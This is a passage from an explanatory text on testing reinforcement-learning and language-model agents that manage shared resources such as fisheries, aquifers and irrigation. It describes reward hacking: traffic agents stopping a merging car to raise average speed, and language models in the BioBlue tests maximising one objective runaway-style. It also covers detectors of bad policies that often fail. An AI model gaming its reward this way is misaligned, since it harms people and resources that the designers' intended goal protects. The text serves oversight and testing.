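Some common resources depend on what people contribute. For example, farms might share the work of refilling an aquifer in wet years and then have to decide how to divide the water. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 people in a network, where each person and their neighbours form a pool. Contributions to a pool grow by half, up to a limit, and a rule then divides the result among the pool's members. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute.

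Equal shares led to collapse because people who contributed nothing got as much as those who contributed. When shares were proportional to contributions, about half of the people kept contributing, but the rest ended up too poor to start again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything, reached about 0.65.

On networks where a few people have many neighbours, a planner trained by reinforcement learning got almost everyone to contribute, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. It was less reliable on new networks and in runs of 20,000 steps, 100 times as long as those it had trained on. On two of the four types of network, contributions later declined and inequality rose. Training succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts when the planner began by imitating three simple rules, and in none without this start.

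The researchers then looked at how the planner divided each pool and wrote a simpler rule that did much the same:

- If the person at the centre of a pool has few neighbours, let that person keep more of it in some situations.
- If the person has a moderate number of neighbours, divide the pool mostly by contribution, with some equal sharing when its members are poor.
- If the person has many neighbours, share the pool more equally when its members are well off.

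This rule kept contributions high on all four types of network, including new ones. Participants could also read and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network. An agency that trains a planner in a simulator might do better to adopt a simplified version of what the planner learned than the planner itself.

### What a planner needs to know

The taxes, the prices and the division of the pools all depend on a central planner that users can't ignore. Researchers can easily build one into a simulator, but a river that crosses borders may have no authority able to collect a tax. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a lead agent isn't always available when people's agents meet in a shared workspace. Hua's group leaves a decentralised version of the tax to future work.

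The planner also needs to know how much harm each agent caused. This is fairly easy in the lake, because every fish caught has the same effect on next year's stock. The tax per fish is therefore the same for every fleet, and the regulator needs only an estimate of the stock and honest catch reports. It is harder with groundwater, because a well beside a spring may do far more harm than an identical well ten kilometres away, and a falling water table could be due to any of the farms or to a dry year. Hua's planner sees every action as it happens, but a regulator could do this only by metering every well.

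The planner's reward can also leave something out. Hua's planner maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, so it ignores effects on anyone or anything without an agent. Suppose two farms share the aquifer under the original numbers, in which heavy pumping from a Low table earns 7. Depleting the aquifer returns 73 to each farm, or 146 in total, compared with a total of 120 for pumping lightly. A planner that maximises the total would therefore have both farms pump heavily. The wetland has no agent, so the planner ignores its loss of 27. Counting that loss would lower the total for heavy pumping to 119, making light pumping slightly better.

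In the network experiment, the planner's reward depended only on the average amount people held, not on how evenly it was distributed. The planner still reduced inequality because people who were too poor could not contribute, which lowered the average. If poverty had not reduced contributions, the reward would have given the planner no incentive to prevent it.

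## Testing a trained policy for overuse

A training curve shows how well an agent scores on its reward. If the reward omits the condition of a wetland, the curve can rise whether or not the wetland survives. The designer therefore has to test the trained policy separately, preferably in a simulator and before anyone connects it to a pump or a quota system.

| Check | Sign of overuse |
|---|---|
| Log quantities that the reward omits | The return rises while one of them gets worse |
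| Compare with doing nothing and with simple rules | The agent does more damage than a simple rule for little or no extra return |
| Run far past the training horizon | The catch holds steady while the stock keeps falling |
| Change prices and limits slightly | Use or damage jumps |
| Start from a depleted stock | The stock stays low or dies out |
| Add measurement errors and slow the growth | The agent keeps taking more than the stock can replace |

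### Logging what the reward omits

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended one. With five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the intended reward.

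In one traffic task, the intended goal was a short average commute time, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small neural networks let a car merge from a ramp, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which outnumbered it, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car was stuck. A log of each car's travel time would have shown the problem immediately. An irrigation agent rewarded for average soil moisture could similarly keep most fields wet by cutting off the field at the end of the canal.

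The log is necessary even when the reward correlates closely with the intended goal. In most of Pan's tests, the two had a strong positive correlation, yet agents still exploited the difference. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward learned from people's preferences as a weighted average of true quality and an irrelevant feature. It gives a similar example, in which the reward looks predictive but training on it lowers the share of acceptable results.

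The designer's list of omitted effects is a good starting point for the log.

### Doing nothing and simple rules

Comparing the agent with a do-nothing policy shows how much of the damage the agent caused, since a water table can also fall because of drought. Comparing the agent with a simple rule shows whether the damage brought any benefit. The walleye study by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues includes several such rules. The table gives the average total reward over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years each.

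| Fishing rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of the stock every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard Canadian precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, sees total mass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, sees total mass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The precautionary rule closes the fishery when the stock is below one level and raises the fishing rate gradually as the stock grows to a second level. Tuning the rule's three settings worked as well as training a neural network, except when only large fish counted toward the reward. In that case, the tuned rule did worse than taking a constant share of the stock. A constant share is a special case of the precautionary rule, so the search must have missed a better setting. Comparing a trained policy with a simple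 rule therefore also helps to detect failed training.

When the reward was total catch, rules with nearly the same score produced very different fishing patterns. The constant rule took about 13% of the catchable fish every year, while the network given average weight as an input fished in bursts. A manager could therefore choose whichever rule does better on the logged quantities and lose very little catch.

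Comparing the agent with more than one simple rule is worthwhile. In their three-species study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also simulated a single species. Constant escapement was the best policy in that case and taking a fixed share did considerably worse, though the two did equally well without random variation. With three species, two of them fished, the fixed share did better than constant escapement. A tester who had compared the agent only with the best single-species rule would have set too low a standard.

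### Running past the training horizon

Suppose a fishing policy takes 0.84 a year from the fishery in the first section, which keeps the stock stable at 7. The water then warms, and the growth rate r falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The stock can now replace at most 0.75 a year, so continuing to take 0.84 would eventually deplete it.

| Year | Catch | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
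| 10 | 0.84 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 41 | 0.79 | 0 |

A 30-year test that recorded only the catch would miss the decline in the stock, which begins in the first year. The tester should check whether the stock is still falling when the run ends and, if so, run the simulation for longer. A long run would also reveal the pumping policy that meets its discounted cap by waiting seven years before depleting the aquifer.

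A test also needs to be long enough to include rare events. In the walleye model, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing an exceptionally large generation of young fish. A 30-year test would miss such an event almost half the time, whereas a 1,000-year run would include 25 on average.

Training runs of a fixed length can also teach an agent to deplete the stock at the end, because nothing after the last year counts. In the version of the aquifer example where heavy pumping from a Low table earns 4, a single farm conserves the water. But if the farm plans for a run that ends after 20 years, its best policy is to pump lightly for 19 years and heavily in the last. The designer should either add the value of the remaining stock to the final reward or train the agent as if the run continued.

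### Sudden changes

The pumping agent's policy changes abruptly when the price passes a threshold, so testing a single price might not reveal that a slightly lower one would lead to the wetland's loss. The designer can retrain the agent with each price and limit raised and lowered by 10% or 20%, and plot the resulting damage. If the damage jumps, the designer should set the price further above the threshold. Repeating each training run with different random seeds helps distinguish a real jump from imperfect learning.

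Pan and colleagues found sudden changes as the agents improved. They varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With four of the five harmful rewards, the intended score dropped sharply once the network reached a certain size, so the gradual trend among smaller networks would not have predicted it.

Other improvements had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, it scored about the same on its reward but worse on the intended goal. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infections gave the agent better information, and its score on the intended goal fell slightly. A water agency should therefore repeat its overuse tests after installing finer valves or better gauges, even if it hasn't retrained the agent.

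More capable agents don't always do worse. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points in the game, which was the intended goal. Another Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks didn't lower the intended score under this reward, but longer training eventually did. Pan and colleagues designed the nine rewards to be flawed, so the five failures don't show how often real rewards fail.

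They also tried to detect bad policies without knowing the intended score, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. For each detector, they calculated the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. If a new dam policy departs sharply from the old release rules, engineers should investigate, but a small departure is not evidence that the policy is safe.

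### Depleted starting stocks

With the original growth rate of 0.4, a quota of 0.84 is sustainable only from a stock above 3. If the stock starts at 2.9, the fleet still catches its full quota for 19 years, and the population dies out in the twentieth. A tester who always starts with a healthy stock would miss this, so it is better to start runs across the range of possible stocks and record the final stock of each.

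A learned policy may also be less accurate for depleted stocks because few of them appear in its training. The fishing agent that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained rarely encountered large stocks, where its errors barely mattered. The same inaccuracy near a collapse threshold could destroy the fishery.

A policy can keep the resource from running out and still fail this check. With a charge of 1.6, the pumping agent preserves a full aquifer but never lets a depleted one recover from Low.

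### Measurement errors and slower growth

Suppose a fishing policy takes 20% of the stock each year, which would keep the stock at its most productive level of 5. If the annual survey overestimates the stock by 25%, the fleet takes 25% of the true stock.

| Survey | Growth rate | Stock settles at | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 25% too high | 0.4 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| Accurate | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
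| 25% too high | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.42 |

The biased survey reduces the stock by a quarter but the catch by only 6%, so the fleet would hardly notice. Combined with slower growth, it reduces the stock by two thirds. The tester should therefore try the errors together as well as separately. Some of the errors should always go in the same direction, because random errors partly cancel out over the years.

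In the walleye study, the surveys of total mass and average weight both had random errors of about 10%. Under the reward for steady catches, the network given average weight reacted strongly to those errors. Its fishing rate became erratic, and it scored 391, compared with 402 for the network given only total mass. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest averaging the weight measurements over several years, using larger networks, and training them for longer.

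The same measurement, average weight, raised the reward by about 30% when only large fish counted toward it. The agent could tell from a drop in average weight that a large generation of young fish had arrived. It stopped fishing while they grew, then took about 75% of the catchable fish in one year. A policy that relies so heavily on one measurement needs testing with larger errors in that measurement, and the study tested only one error level.

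In the three-species study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues instead altered the parameters of the fish population model at random and found that the trained agent still generally outperformed constant escapement. But their simulated manager measured every population exactly, and the fleets caught exactly what the manager ordered, so the result doesn't show how the agent would perform with poor surveys or illegal fishing.

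### A field test in an almond orchard

Some errors appear only outside the simulator. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes a test on six almond trees in California. Each night, the agent decided how much water to give the trees. Its reward was negative if the soil became too wet or too dry. Otherwise, the reward was positive, and it was larger when the agent used less water.

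With one decision a day, training in a real orchard would have taken an estimated 384 years. The researchers therefore trained the agent in a soil simulator, calibrated with two months of measurements from the trees and run with ten years of weather data. For the field test, they added a safety override that used a soil model to predict the moisture resulting from each irrigation. If the prediction fell outside the healthy range, the system instead used a standard method that replaces the water lost since the last irrigation. Over 15 days, the system used 9.52% less water than the standard method without harming the trees.

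The override used the soil model from the simulator in which the agent had trained. If that model underestimates how fast a sandy patch dries, the agent may give too little water and the override may fail to intervene. An independent check, such as a moisture sensor that triggers irrigation directly, would avoid this error. The tester should also log how often the override acts, because frequent interventions would mean that the standard method was controlling much of the irrigation.

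The 15-day test also included only 15 decisions, all in similar weather. It showed that the equipment works and that the trees survived, but it was too short to measure the effect on the almond harvest or on the aquifer supplying the water.

### Language models that lose their balance

Agents based on language models need long tests too. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple tasks. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, it received the instructions, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

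| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a stock that regrows faster when more of it remains | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Hold one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Hold two independent quantities near their targets | Both models drove one quantity far above its target in some runs |
| Divide 10 units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns | Both tended to give everything to one objective |

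The harvesting task used a field of up to 20 potatoes. A model could take 5 from a full field at every step, and the field would refill each time. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, which was too few. Claude 3.5 Haiku overharvested, which slowed regrowth but did not exhaust the field. An empty field was not supposed to regrow, according to the instructions, but it always grew back at least one potato, so the task couldn't test whether a model would destroy a resource permanently.

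The most extreme failures came from the task with two targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until that quantity was 227 above its target. By then, the model was earning at most 10 points per step for consumption and losing more than 2,000 for overshooting. An agent that never acted would have ended about 100 below the target on average, so the model did worse on this quantity than if it had done nothing. In another run, it increased the amount it added by 5 at a time until it was adding 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

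In the dividing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first objective. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Even without the penalty for imbalance, its reward was about 25% lower than with an even final split. In the last step, it lost 460 points to the penalty and gained less than 1. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed. In one failed run, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 and 1,105.

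Averaging those last two runs gives totals of about 600 and 630, which look well balanced. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta therefore recommend reading individual runs. They add that once a model starts maximising one quantity, it usually doesn't recover.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happened. They call the failures systematic but note that some runs succeeded to the end. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) says the models flip "occasionally" and proposes measuring how often and when they do. In the published examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate failures, the slide began between step 2 and step 67.

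These failures differ from those caused by a missing cost, because the rewards already penalised the excess heavily and the models could see the penalties. One hypothesis is that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The experiment didn't include a test of this, such as hiding the models' past actions from them. A later abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why the problem arises only with more than one objective.

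The required format may also have made the tasks harder, because the models could reply only with numbers. The crop-management model that Gui and colleagues trained often did much better when it wrote out its reasoning first. Both models are also old, and evidence about newer ones comes from other tests. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2025 replication of the shared-resource experiments, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better than their ordinary counterparts but needed more computation. The newer models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested still overdrew a shared energy reserve. A water agency considering a language model should therefore test the exact model it plans to use for hundreds of steps, and repeat the test when the supplier updates it.

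### Recording the reward and who watches it

Test results are easy to lose when staff leave or someone changes the reward. As a remedy, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, called a Reward Report, that the operator updates for as long as the system runs. It describes what the system optimises and why, whom it affects, how its designers tested it, and what should prompt a review. It also separates performance metrics, which the system optimises, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward.

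For the pumping agent, some of the entries might be:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reward | The farm's yearly profit minus a charge of 3 for each Low year, with a discount factor of 0.9 |
| Known omissions | Neighbours' wells, sinking ground |
| Oversight metrics | Water table, area of wetland, number of dry wells |
| Test results | Preserves a full aquifer and restores a depleted one |
| Person responsible | The irrigation district's hydrologist, who checks the metrics every month |
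| Reasons for a review | A Low year, a dry well, a retrained agent, new pumps or gauges |
| History | Every change to the reward, with its date and reason |

The entry on omissions matters most for overuse. A later manager can learn from it that the designers knew about the neighbours' wells and left them out, so that nobody mistakes a high return for evidence that the wells are safe. The oversight metrics show whether the omission is doing harm. The hydrologist also needs the authority to stop the pumps, because otherwise the district could record the damage every month and keep pumping.
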